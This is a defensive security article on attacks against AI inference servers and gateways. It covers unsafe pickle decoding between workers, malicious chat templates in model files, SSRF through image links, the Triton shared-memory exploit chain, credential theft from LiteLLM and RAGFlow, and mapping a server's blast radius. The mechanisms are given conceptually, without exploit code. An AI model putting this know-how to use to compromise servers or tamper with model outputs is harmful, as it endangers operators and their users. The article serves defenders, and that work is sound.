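# Compromised AI inference servers: how attackers move on from them, and how to contain the damage

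## What an inference server is and what it is connected to

An inference server is a machine or service that loads a trained AI model and answers requests from other software. Most chatbots and coding assistants send text over a network to an inference server and get text back, rather than running a model themselves. The program on the server that runs the model is called the inference engine. vLLM and SGLang are engines for large language models, while NVIDIA's Triton runs many kinds of models.

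An attacker who takes over an inference server can use it to reach other systems, copy what it holds, or change the answers it gives. The damage depends heavily on what the operator has connected to the server and with what permissions. Securing the server therefore starts with listing the parts that handle a request and what each can read.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a shop's support assistant can issue refunds. When a customer writes in about a broken kettle, the shop's application adds its own instructions, the customer's order history and a list of actions the model may request, then sends it all as a prompt. The prompt is therefore much more sensitive than the complaint alone.

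It first reaches an AI gateway, a proxy between applications and models that routes requests and often holds the keys to model providers. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the steps in one open-source gateway. The application presents a virtual key, a credential issued by the gateway. The gateway looks for the key in a cache, then in a PostgreSQL database if the cache doesn't have it, and checks that the key is valid and within its budget. It then applies rate limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. A router picks a destination and tries another if the first fails. The destination may be a commercial provider or, in the shop's case, an inference server that the company runs itself.

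The gateway handles the prompt as readable text and needs a working credential for every destination that requires one. According to Microsoft (2026), a LiteLLM gateway may hold provider keys, its own master key, virtual-key records, database connection strings, routing settings and policy data for each tenant (a customer or team that shares the system). Microsoft advises treating gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores". Tier 0 is the administrators' term for the systems that control all the others.

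Suppose the customer sends a link to a photo of the kettle. For providers that don't accept image links, LiteLLM downloads the picture itself, up to 50 MB by default, and passes on the data. Any such feature needs protection against server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests, often to internal addresses that the attacker can't reach directly. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives a nearly identical example, in which a service that fetches images from any link will also fetch pages from the company's intranet unless it checks the address.

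Large installations add another hop. In llm-d, a serving system for clusters of machines, a proxy consults an "endpoint picker" before it forwards a request. According to llm-d's *Architecture*, the picker scores the available servers on their current load and on whether they already have the relevant text cached.

The request now reaches the inference server itself. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes three kinds of process that share the work. The API server process is the front end. It accepts the request, holds the prompt in plain text, loads any images or audio, and converts the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model works on. For a conversation, it also applies the chat template, a text pattern stored with the model that turns the conversation into model input and marks, for instance, where the shop's instructions stop and the customer's message begins.

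Behind it, the engine core decides which requests run next and hands the work to worker processes, one for each graphics processor (GPU). A server with four GPUs usually runs six processes in total. Each worker loads its share of the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The vLLM developers give the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 810 GB, or roughly 50 GB on each of 16 GPUs. The GPUs compute with the weights, so the weights have to be loaded in usable form.

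The engine core also manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. For long documents and conversations, the cache takes up tens of gigabytes per session, according to Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs in Cloud*. The cache is sensitive data, even though it looks like meaningless numbers to a person. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, reconstructed users' prompts from it, which is possible because each entry corresponds to one token of the input. Their method also requires the model's weights, but an intruder who controls the inference server has both the weights and the cache.

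Luo and colleagues note that operators almost always process, move and store the KV cache unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow every answer. The cache does not always stay on the GPU. llm-d can move it to ordinary memory or to a solid-state disk, so the kettle complaint may end up on a disk that nobody thinks of as holding customer data. llm-d can also have one worker process the prompt and another generate the answer, in which case the cache crosses the network between them.

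The answer travels back the same way, as tokens to the front end and then as text to the gateway and the application. In this case it is a tool call, a structured model output that specifies an action for other software to perform. The application then carries out the action, which here is to refund 40 euros on this order.

After the response is sent, the gateway writes its logs. By default, LiteLLM records cost, token counts and identity, but not the text. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* explains that an administrator can turn on storage of prompts and responses from the web interface without a restart. An intruder with the same access could do so too. The inference engine has a separate request log, which is off by default in vLLM, according to Red Hat's documentation. The gateway can also send data to outside services such as Langfuse and Datadog. Turning off prompt storage for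 one team in LiteLLM affects only the gateway's own spend records, so the outside services still receive the text. An operator who believes prompts aren't logged therefore has at least three places to check, namely the gateway, the inference engine and any connected outside services.

### The connections around the path

An inference server also has standing connections to several systems outside the request path, including model storage. When the server starts, it loads the weights, configuration and chat template from a storage service or a public model hub, often using a credential that it keeps afterwards. Anyone who can write to that storage can change what the server runs after its next restart.

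The container orchestrator, usually Kubernetes, starts the server's programs, places them on machines and restarts them when they fail. It also gives software a service account, an identity with its own credentials and permissions. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* describes this as a "non-human account" that a program can use to identify itself to the interface that controls the cluster. An inference server's service account might be able to read just one configuration file, or every password in the cluster if someone gave it broad access during setup for convenience.

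The gateway's database holds keys, teams and spending records for everyone who uses the gateway. According to vLLM's logging documentation, the Prometheus monitoring system typically collects metrics from the inference server every 15 to 60 seconds, while load balancers and the orchestrator call a health check. Autoscaling software starts or stops servers based on figures it reads, such as queue length. Network rules must allow all this traffic, and an overly broad rule for the monitoring system can also expose the rest of the server's interface.

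The last connection is to the applications that use the server's answers. This link can be dangerous even though the server only sends replies, because the shop's application has permission to pay out money and does so based on what the reply contains.

### Why ordinary web-server habits fall short

An operator can usually treat a web server as disposable, because it keeps little between requests, the valuable data sits in a database behind it, and a replacement starts in seconds. Noor and colleagues describe how the KV cache ended this arrangement for language models by making previously stateless servers hold a great deal of state.

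Much of that state serves many users at once. To make full use of expensive GPUs, an engine processes different people's requests in one batch and reuses cached text between them. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tester to send vLLM and SGLang valid requests that overlapped in unusual ways. The tests used a small model and ran for eight hours per campaign. The paper reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the engines' developers have confirmed. One fault in the KV cache caused a user's answer to contain a wrong value copied from somebody else's request, and the server reported no error. The separation between customers on a shared engine therefore depends on the engine's own code, which has bugs.

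The links between workers are weaker still. A model too large for one machine runs on several that constantly exchange data, and vLLM's *Security* describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default". The underlying PyTorch software sends messages unencrypted, has no authorization step, and accepts connections from anywhere. Its developers chose this design for speed, assuming that only trusted machines share the network. Even on a single machine, PyTorch may listen on every network interface. *Security* recommends an isolated network with a firewall, but this no longer protects the links once an attacker controls a machine inside that network.

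The software also changes fast. llm-d joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation at its entry level in March 2026, and CNCF now counts 2,822 contributors, up 130% on the previous period. Contributor counts measure activity rather than quality, but this much change makes it hard for an operator to know what a given release exposes. Operators also have some reason to put off patches, because costly GPUs stand idle while a server starts. Noor and colleagues put cold starts at tens of seconds to minutes in services that start servers on demand, mostly because of the time it takes to move the weights.

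The model weights in an inference server's memory are also more valuable to a thief than a web server's program, because anyone who copies the weights has the model itself, and its owner cannot recall the copy. Tampered answers are harder to spot than a defaced web page. If an attacker changes a refund in the model's output from 40 euros to 400, it looks like any other refund.

### What attackers want, and how much control they need

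The attacker may be an outsider on the internet, a customer with a valid key, another tenant on badly isolated shared hardware, or an insider with privileged access. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) includes the last two in its threat list. The attacker may also be an AI agent, whether or not a person directs it.

*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company Wiz, lists four consequences of a server takeover: theft of the model, exposure of data, manipulated responses, and attacks on other systems. The first two both involve copying, so they can be grouped as one aim, giving an attacker three aims in all.

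Lateral movement is an attacker's move from one compromised system to others. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* notes that attackers may do this with legitimate credentials and the network's own tools, which is stealthier than installing anything. An intruder who finds the database password on the gateway and logs in to the database has moved laterally. The blast radius is everything an attacker could reach or change after taking over one system. If the database also holds the keys of three other departments, those departments are inside the blast radius of the shop's gateway, even if the intruder never looks at the keys.

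To copy data out of an inference server, an attacker needs a network route. Egress control limits where a system may send data and how much. For example, a rule might let the inference server reply to the gateway but not open connections of its own. Altering outputs requires no new route, because the changed answers leave by the normal one. Attackers also mine cryptocurrency on compromised machines, as Microsoft observed, or shut a service down. Both cost the owner money, but neither by itself gives the attacker access to other systems.

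What an attacker can do toward each aim depends on the level of control.

| Control of | Moving on | Copying data | Altering outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The API | Only through features that fetch links or call tools | Replies to the attacker's own requests, plus leaks through faults like those Zhao and colleagues found | Normally the attacker's own answers only |
| The server process | Every credential the process can read and every address it can contact | Prompts, answers, KV cache and weights that pass through it | Any answer it handles, including only those for chosen users |
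| The host | Also the credentials of other programs on the machine | Also their memory and disks | Also the local logs that would show the change |

Access to a vLLM server's API can allow more than sending prompts and reading replies. Even when an operator sets an API key, the server checks it only on certain paths, and anyone who can reach the port can use functions that pause generation or update the model's weights. An attacker might therefore change the answers that everyone gets without breaking into the server itself. The vLLM developers recommend a reverse proxy, which sits in front of the server and forwards only requests to paths on an approved list.

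To get from the API to the process, an attacker usually needs remote code execution, which means running their own program on someone else's machine over a network. In the Triton flaws that Wiz found, for example, an error message revealed the name of a private memory area, and a missing check then let outsiders read and write there. One of these flaws is listed publicly as CVE-2025-23319, an identifier administrators can use to look up NVIDIA's fix in version 25.07.

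The server process often runs in a container, which confines a program to its own files and its own view of the machine. The container helps protect the host, but not reliably. Wiz had earlier disclosed two flaws in NVIDIA software that let a program escape its container.

Once an attacker controls a host, the host's reports about itself can't be trusted. Attestation is meant to address this by providing cryptographic evidence, rooted in the processor rather than the operating system, of which hardware and software a machine is running. A key service could, for example, withhold the decryption key for the weights until a machine proves that it started the approved software. Hardware that supports attestation can also shield memory from the rest of the host, though Luo and colleagues point out that high-throughput systems deliberately keep the KV cache outside the protected area.

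## Finding the ways in and deciding what to fix first

An operator starts securing inference servers by listing every server and its software versions, finding out who can reach each interface, and matching the versions to published security advisories. For each flaw that applies, the operator then patches the software, disables the affected feature or isolates the server.

### Listing the servers and who can reach them

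Teams often deploy model-serving software outside the usual security review, according to *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), an attack report by the cloud security company Sysdig. The official register of approved software may therefore miss the servers that most need attention. Bills for GPU machines and the orchestrator's list of running containers are better places to look.

The list should cover each engine's components as well as its version number. Engines include third-party code, such as image and video decoders, and a flaw in a decoder can become a flaw in the engine. Some components run even if the operator didn't choose them. Wiz points out that Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python, also does some of the work for models assigned to other backends, so an operator with no Python models may still be running it. The list should also record which features are on and where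 each model file came from, because some flaws depend on one or the other.

A server usually has several interfaces, including one for prompts, one for monitoring and one for traffic between workers. For each, the operator needs to know which machines can connect and whether they must present a credential. The operator can start by checking the configuration files, but it is safer to try connecting from several places, such as the public internet, an office laptop and an unrelated container in the same cluster.

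A single setting can expose a server to other machines. LMCache is open-source software that stores KV cache and shares it between engines such as vLLM. It can run as a separate server, which by default listens only on localhost, so only programs on the same machine can connect to it. But LMCache's own example Kubernetes deployment listened on every network interface, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). An operator who copied the example may have opened the port to other machines without noticing.

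### What internet scans have found

Several companies have counted AI software that anyone on the internet can contact. Their totals differ widely because they count different things.

The broadest count comes from Censys, which scans all public IPv4 addresses, the older and still dominant type of internet address. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the number of servers on which Censys found AI software open to the internet rose by 63%, from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. The most common product, on 113,926 servers, was n8n, a workflow automation tool that connects AI models to services such as Slack. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many inference servers are exposed. Censys also cautions that exposure alone doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable.

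According to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026), researchers at Mysterium VPN reported 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a login at the web-server level. Some of the others may check credentials inside the application, so the 2% figure probably understates how many had some protection. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted only servers that ran Ollama, a popular tool for running models on one's own machine, and required no authentication, and found 12,269.

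Wiz researchers scanned internet-facing LiteLLM gateways and tested whether they accepted the example administrator key. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 294 of 3,074 did. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes the same group as gateways that either accept a default master key or require no authentication. Under either description, a stranger could get into these 294 gateways. Operators can quickly run the same test on their own gateways before they look at any advisory.

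None of these scans covers servers on private networks, which is where many companies keep their inference servers.

### Unsafe decoding of messages between workers

An engine's workers must turn Python objects into bytes and back to exchange messages. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, can contain instructions as well as data, and Python carries out those instructions while decoding a message. Anyone who can send a pickle message to a worker can therefore run code on it. This is acceptable between trusted programs on one machine, but not on a network port that accepts messages from anyone.

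Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how the mistake spread. In 2024 the company's researchers found it in Meta's Llama Stack, which received the messages through the ZeroMQ messaging library. They then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also searched the internet for ZeroMQ's distinctive greeting and found thousands of open sockets. Some may not belong to inference servers, since other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ, but Oligo says some clearly belonged to production inference servers.

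The vendors chose different fixes. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to MessagePack, formats that the software can decode as plain data. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a checksum that only someone with a shared secret can produce, so workers can reject messages from anyone else. An HMAC protects less well against lateral movement than against outsiders, because an attacker who controls one worker probably has the secret too. vLLM's developers made a newer engine design the default in place of the vulnerable one, so anyone still running an old release should check which design is active.

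When Oligo published its account, Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete. Oligo calls such cases "shadow vulnerabilities" because they persist without a CVE. A scanner that looks up CVE numbers will miss them. In May 2026 Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in open-source packages, still listed no fixed version for an unsafe-decoding flaw in SGLang.

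LMCache had the same fault. On October 7, 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, which has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to The Hacker News, LMCache's separate cache server accepted messages without authentication and decoded part of each one with pickle before checking the message's type. An attacker could run code with a single message, and in the official container images that code ran as root, the account with full control of the container. The flaw affects versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5, except for copies of LMCache that run inside a single vLLM process, which don't open the server's port.

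No fix was available on the day of disclosure, but by October 16 there was one in version 0.5.6. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), the new version replaces pickle with MessagePack, and its example deployments listen only on localhost and no longer run as root. The message format also changed, so operators should expect to upgrade the cache server and its workers together. Six further reports about LMCache, all from one GitHub account, allege among other things that outsiders can read other tenants' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed any of these reports when The Hacker News covered them.

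This kind of flaw keeps recurring. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) records a critical case in another engine, LightLLM, in September 2026. *CVE-2026-76850* describes one from a month earlier in LMDeploy, an engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory. LMDeploy decoded messages from other workers with pickle and checked their type only afterwards, when any hidden code had already run. An attacker could also give the engine the address of a machine to connect to. A firewall that blocks incoming traffic on the worker port wouldn't stop this, because the engine opens the connection. LMDeploy 0.16.0 fixes the flaw.

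### Model files that carry programs

Along with its large table of numbers, a model file often contains text that the engine processes as code. One example is the chat template, which is written in Jinja2, a small template language with conditions and loops. A carelessly written program that fills in a Jinja2 template can end up running arbitrary Python.

SGLang had this flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in its reranking feature, which sorts documents by relevance to a query. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, attributes it to the lack of a sandbox to limit what a template could do. An attacker could publish a model with a malicious template in GGUF, a common format that packs weights and settings into one file. After an operator downloaded and loaded the model, the next reranking request would run the attacker's code. That request could come from an ordinary user,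 so the attacker would not need to contact the server.

CERT/CC recommended rendering templates in Jinja2's sandboxed mode and said that the maintainers had not responded. Sources disagree about whether version 0.5.11 fixed the reranking flaw. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, an entry generated with AI, says that the project merged the sandboxing change on April 29, 2026 and released it in that version, but Snyk's listing for 0.5.11 still included the flaw in May. An operator can check whether the reranking code in the installed release uses the sandboxed mode. Upgrading to 0.5.11 isn't enough either way, because the same Wiz entry lists two more critical SGLang flaws from July 30, CVE-2026-15971 and CVE-2026-15976, without a fix.

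The Hacker News points to two earlier flaws similar to SGLang's, one from 2024 in llama_cpp_python, a package for running models from Python, and one that vLLM's developers fixed in late 2025. Some models can also bring in code through Python files that the engine needs in order to load them. An engine normally asks the operator for permission to run these files, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that LMDeploy 0.12.3 and earlier had the permission permanently switched on in several places. There was no patch when INCIBE published the entry in June.

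Until a fix is in place, the operator can restrict the server to models from verified sources and compare each file's checksum with the publisher's. A matching checksum shows that nobody changed the file in transit, but not that the publisher is honest.

### Media parsing

When the shop's customer sends a photo or video of the broken kettle, a program has to decode it. Decoders are long, complex programs, often written in languages that don't prevent memory errors, and they process files made by strangers.

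The vLLM flaw CVE-2026-22778 combines two faults that together let an attacker run code on the server by sending it a link to a malicious video. The first fault was that vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error message that included a memory address. Operating systems normally load programs at random memory addresses, so an attacker who has found a memory error must guess where things are. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the leaked address cut the number of possible guesses from 4 billion to about 8. The second fault was that the JPEG 2000 image decoder could write past the end of its memory area.

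vLLM doesn't require an API key by default, and GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), a copy of the project's own advisory, says the attack also worked on servers with a key, through a path where the server didn't check it.

Versions 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 are affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the memory error to a separately numbered decoder flaw, CVE-2025-9951, and offers no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards. GitLab notes in its advisory database that servers without a video model aren't affected, so a company that doesn't need its video models can avoid the flaw by no longer serving them. Red Hat doesn't offer this as a workaround because it wants one that suits a wide range of customers, and it can't tell all of them to give up video.

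Version 0.14.1 is out of date because of later flaws. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw in versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x that lets outsiders exhaust a server's memory through the Nemotron-VL model. Version 0.30.0, released in September 2026, fixes a crash in servers that use LMCache's separate cache server. Neither flaw lets an attacker take over the machine, but both can take it offline.

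### Server-side request forgery

An attacker doesn't always need to run code. LMDeploy accepts image links in chat requests and downloads the images itself. Before version 0.12.3, it didn't check whether a link pointed to an internal address (CVE-2026-33626). Even when the address didn't belong to a web server, the error could reveal that something was listening there.

Sysdig recorded an attack on its honeypot, a decoy server that its owner watches for attacks, which was running a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy. The attacker made ten requests in eight minutes. The first targeted the cloud provider's metadata service, which can give a machine temporary credentials for its cloud account. The attacker also looked for databases on the same machine, tested whether the server could connect to outside systems, and probed an administrative function that disconnects workers from each other.

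For operators who can't upgrade, Sysdig suggests using a proxy to remove or rewrite image links, or turning off vision models. The proxy is less disruptive because the shop could still accept photos if its application downloaded and checked them itself, then sent the image data instead of a link. The proxy would have to let that data through.

Attackers have also used a flaw of this kind in MLflow, a platform for tracking machine-learning experiments and managing the resulting models. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported in August that hackers were stealing credentials and secrets through CVE-2026-64849, which is rated critical. Even where MLflow doesn't answer prompts itself, it often sits close to the servers that do. Operators should check the project's own advisory for the fixed version and, until they have installed it, restrict MLflow's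 inbound and outbound connections.

### How small faults in Triton led to a takeover

The chain Wiz found in NVIDIA's Triton combines faults that each look minor on their own. Triton's Python backend has one part that receives requests and a separate process that runs the model. For speed, they exchange data through shared memory, which both can read and write and which programs find by name. The backend's design relied on outsiders not knowing that name.

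Triton also has a documented shared memory feature. A client can put a large input into its own shared memory region and give Triton the region's name, which avoids sending the data over the network.

The attack began with an unusually large request that caused an error. The error message contained the full name of the backend's private memory area. Triton then let the attacker register that name through the public feature, as if the area were the attacker's own. Ordinary inference requests could then read and write that memory.

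Besides inputs and outputs, that memory held the queue of messages between the two processes and pointers, which are values a program uses to find where in memory to look next. Wiz describes two ways an attacker could use this access to run code, by corrupting the pointers or by forging messages, but withholds the details.

When a client registers a memory area, Triton should check that the area belongs to a client and isn't one of Triton's own. That check would have stopped this attack by making the leaked name useless. Removing the name from the error message would also have stopped it, but the name might still have leaked another way, for example through a log file. Operators need to update both the Triton server and the Python backend.

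The exploit chain for the vLLM media flaw also started with an error message that revealed too much. An operator who fixes only flaws rated critical might put off an information leak for months, even when it makes another flaw far easier to exploit. Operators can avoid this by checking whether an advisory mentions a chain and treating every flaw in the chain as urgently as the worst one. Operators can also have the gateway replace detailed errors with generic ones and keep the details in a protected log.

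### Is an internal server safe?

Keeping a server off the internet protects it only partly, though many operators assume it is enough. A private server doesn't appear in scans like those by Censys, and an attacker can't try a new exploit on it directly. But several of the flaws above don't require a direct connection.

One way attackers can get in is through a model file. In CERT/CC's scenario, they could compromise the SGLang server even if its network accepted no incoming traffic from outside, because the operator downloads the malicious file and a colleague's request triggers it.

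Forwarded requests are another way in. The shop's vLLM server may accept connections only from the gateway, but the gateway passes on what customers send. If a customer submits a link to a malicious video and the application includes it in the prompt, the request comes from a trusted machine with a valid key, so the firewall allows it.

The third route is through another compromised machine. According to The Hacker News, JFrog advised making LMCache's port reachable only from the local machine or a trusted cluster network, but warned that a firewall only lowers the risk, since any host that can still connect can run code. On a cluster with hundreds of containers, that might include a forgotten test application with its own flaw.

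Attackers can sometimes reach even services that listen only on localhost. An attacker on Sysdig's honeypot used LMDeploy to probe such services. The flaw allowed only simple fetches, so the attacker could use it to detect a database but not to send it arbitrary commands. Still, a service that requires no password because only local programs can reach it depends on every one of those programs refusing to make such requests for an outsider.

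A private network gives the operator more time, but the flaw still needs fixing. How much more depends on who can send content to the server and what else runs on that network.

### How quickly attackers act

Servers on the internet can be attacked within hours of a vulnerability's disclosure. Sysdig saw the first attack on its LMDeploy honeypot 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. No exploit code was public yet, but the advisory named the affected file and the missing check, which Sysdig concludes was enough detail for someone to write an exploit. Sysdig adds that a language model could also write one from such an advisory, though nothing in the recorded session shows whether this attacker used a model.

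The figure comes from a single attacker and one company's decoys, and somebody may have attacked a real server earlier. LMDeploy's developers had also published the advisory in their own repository on April 18, almost three days before Sysdig's count begins. Counted from then, the gap was about three and a half days. Sysdig leaves that time out because the main database doesn't show such notices, and people have to watch each project's repository to see them. A defender who had subscribed to LMDeploy's repository would have had almost three extra days to act.

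On this evidence, Sysdig seems right that monthly patching is too slow. A company that patches on the first of each month would have left a public LMDeploy server unpatched for more than a week after the first attack. Sysdig does have an interest in this conclusion, because it sells tools that detect attacks.

Wiz ran a 90-day honeypot study that recorded what attackers do once they are in. Antipov (2026), in *Исследователи заглянули в тёмную сторону ИИ и увидели рабочий криминальный конвейер*, reports that they no longer just install a cryptocurrency miner. They also study how popular AI platforms work internally, extract keys from running processes, check which models are available and disguise their malicious files. The study suggests that even opportunistic attackers now know AI servers are valuable, but it can't show how often attackers break into real companies, because decoys mostly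 attract people who scan the internet for easy targets.

Flaws sometimes become public before a patch is available, which gives attackers a head start. The LMCache flaw was public for up to nine days before operators could install a fixed version. During that time, they could only disable the separate cache server or isolate it. By contrast, Wiz reported the Triton flaws to NVIDIA on May 15, 2025 and published them on August 4, the same day the patch came out.

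### Patch, disable or isolate

Of the three, only patching removes the vulnerability, and it works however the attacker reaches the server. But it takes the longest, because a new engine version may change a model's speed or output and so needs testing first. A patch can also be incomplete, as Oligo found with SGLang.

Disabling a feature takes minutes and requires no new code. It makes most sense when nobody uses the feature. The operator should then confirm that the feature is off on every path, because a setting may cover less than its name suggests, as vLLM's API key does.

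Isolation is the best choice when no patch exists or when the operator doesn't yet know which feature is at fault. It also gives some protection against undiscovered flaws. It has to cover outgoing connections too, or it wouldn't stop the LMDeploy worker flaw from being exploited. It doesn't protect against a malicious model file that the operator chooses to load.

These measures work well in sequence. If attacks can start within half a day, the operator should be able to disable the vulnerable feature or isolate the server within hours, then test and apply the patch within days. This is realistic only with some preparation, such as writing a gateway rule in advance that removes media links.

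| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 | 0.5.6 | Keep the cache server on localhost or a trusted network |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-76850 | 0.9.2 to before 0.16.0 | 0.16.0 | Require API keys and block the distributed-serving paths |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-5760 | Before 0.5.11 | 0.5.11, though Snyk's listing conflicts | Block reranking and load only verified models |
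| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 | Stop serving video models |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | Before 0.12.3 | 0.12.3 | Remove image links or turn off vision models |
| Triton, CVE-2025-23319 and two related flaws | Before 25.07 | 25.07 | Restrict who can reach the server |

The fixed versions are minimums. An operator who upgraded LMDeploy to 0.12.3 to stop the request forgery still had the unsafe decoding. On November 26, OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0* (2026) reported that outsiders can exhaust the memory of servers running any of these versions, including 0.16.0, through another distributed-serving function. It usually makes sense to upgrade to the newest stable release and check the advisories again, rather than stop at the version named in an old one.

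Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw to fix first. The LMCache flaw's 9.8 score applies to a server that other machines can reach, and a copy that listens only on localhost is much less urgent. The US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities is useful, but a flaw's absence from it proves little. The LMDeploy request forgery flaw wasn't in the catalog when Sysdig published its report, even though Sysdig had just watched someone exploit it. Better guides are whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, who can send data to the affected feature, and what an attacker could get from the server.

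Suppose the shop's company finds four outdated servers. One runs LMDeploy 0.12.2 and accepts image links from customers. The company should fix this one first, because attackers are known to use this flaw and anyone can send a link. It should block the links and the distributed-serving paths the same day, replace any cloud credentials the server had, as Sysdig advises, and then upgrade well past 0.12.3. The second server runs LMCache 0.5.5 and listens on every interface inside the cluster. Nobody outside the cluster can reach it, but any compromised container could take it over with one message, so the company should restrict the port at once and upgrade within days.

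An SGLang 0.5.10 server that runs only models the company trained itself can wait a little longer, as long as nobody loads a downloaded model in the meantime and the reranking function stays internal. The last server, which runs vLLM 0.13 with a text-only model, can wait for the next planned maintenance. A scanner would probably put it at the top of the list because its version is in the range affected by a flaw that lets attackers run code, but that flaw applies only to servers running a video model.

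## Mapping what a compromised server could reach

Patches don't fix undiscovered flaws, so an operator also needs to know what an intruder could reach after taking over the server. The easiest way to find out is to draw a map.

### Drawing the map

Each point on the map is a system, such as a database, storage, another server or an account with an outside company. An arrow runs from A to B if someone who controls A could use it to read, change or run something on B. A stored password, a permission or an open connection can create an arrow.

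The operator starts at the inference server and marks every point its arrows lead to, then repeats this from each newly marked point until there are no new ones. The marked points are the server's blast radius. Each counts once, no matter how many arrows lead to it.

Labeling each arrow with what it permits shows whether the path continues. An intruder who can only read the model storage can copy the models. One who can also write to it can replace them, which adds an arrow from the storage to every server that loads models from it. Even read access can extend the path if one of the files contains a password.

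Some arrows need both a credential and a network route. The password to a private database is useless to an intruder who controls no machine that can connect to the database. A model provider's key usually works from anywhere on the internet, so an intruder who has copied it can use it even if the server itself cannot contact the provider.

The operator should search the running server for credentials, query the orchestrator and the cloud provider for the permissions of the server's identities, and try to open connections from inside the server's container. Architecture diagrams are a poor starting point because they show only planned connections.

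### Credentials in the process and its database

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes three intrusions that Microsoft investigated. All three systems were the kind of software that companies run next to an inference engine, and they held similar credentials, but none was an inference engine itself.

One was a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft observed the gateway process launching a program that read the process's environment, the list of settings a program receives when it starts. Operators often put passwords there for convenience. The attacker's program picked out the model providers' keys, the gateway's master key and the connection details for its PostgreSQL database, then sent them to the attacker. Another program used those details to log in to the database and copy the tables of model settings and virtual keys. On a map, this is an arrow from the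 gateway to its database and more arrows from the database to the provider accounts.

Microsoft infers with high confidence that the attacker probably got in through the gateway's exposed interface. The activity fits two known flaws. CVE-2026-42271 lets a logged-in user run commands through a function for testing connections to tools, and CVE-2026-48710, in the web framework Starlette, can let an outsider skip the login. Microsoft considers this combination the likely explanation but has not confirmed it.

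A gateway may also have an identity in the company's cloud account. When Wiz tested LiteLLM gateways that accepted the example administrator key, this access led to cloud permissions as well as provider keys, according to The Hacker News. Such an identity is easy to miss when mapping because its credentials may come from the cloud's metadata service rather than a file.

The second system was RAGFlow, which finds relevant documents and adds them to a model's prompt. The attacker changed RAGFlow's startup files so that the application loaded a small extra program each time it ran. Whenever someone entered the settings for a model provider, this program copied the key, the model's name and the provider's address and sent them out. It suppressed its own errors, so RAGFlow kept working even if the copying failed.

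Microsoft knows less about how this intrusion began. It saw the RAGFlow server fetch an address that the attacker had supplied, and several days later saw the attacker's code running in the same service. Microsoft is confident that the attacker got in through the exposed application, but has low confidence about which flaw, if any, the attacker used. It lists several published flaws as candidates without choosing one.

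A map of only the keys stored on that server would have missed the ones this attacker was after, because nobody had entered them yet. The map also needs to include credentials that people will enter later. If a company replaced a stolen key through the altered RAGFlow service, the attacker would get the new one too.

### The orchestrator's own powers

Anyone who can send commands to an orchestrator can reach every machine it manages without needing a separate flaw or password for each.

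In Kubernetes, how far those orders go depends on the service account. A permission can also be broader than it sounds. An account allowed to create workloads in one section of a cluster can usually reach the passwords and other service accounts in that section, because it can create a workload that uses them. The operator should therefore draw arrows for what a permission makes possible, which may be much more than the inference server normally does with it.

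The clearest case of attackers using an orchestrator this way involves Ray, an open-source framework that runs Python programs, including AI training and serving, across many machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a campaign that their team at Oligo Security identified in early November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers looked for Ray clusters whose job interface was open to the internet and required no login. Ray runs any job a client submits, so the attackers ran their own code by submitting it as a job.

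That gave them one machine. To reach the rest, they had Ray list every live machine in the cluster and submitted a separate job for each, so Ray's own scheduler delivered the malicious program. Wiz gives the same account and notes that spreading this way needed no additional exploits. One of the clusters had more than a thousand active machines, which would cost over $3 million a year at list price.

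The attackers also used captured clusters to search the internet for more. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted over 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand when Oligo disclosed an earlier campaign in March 2024. Only some of these were vulnerable or already compromised, and some were decoys.

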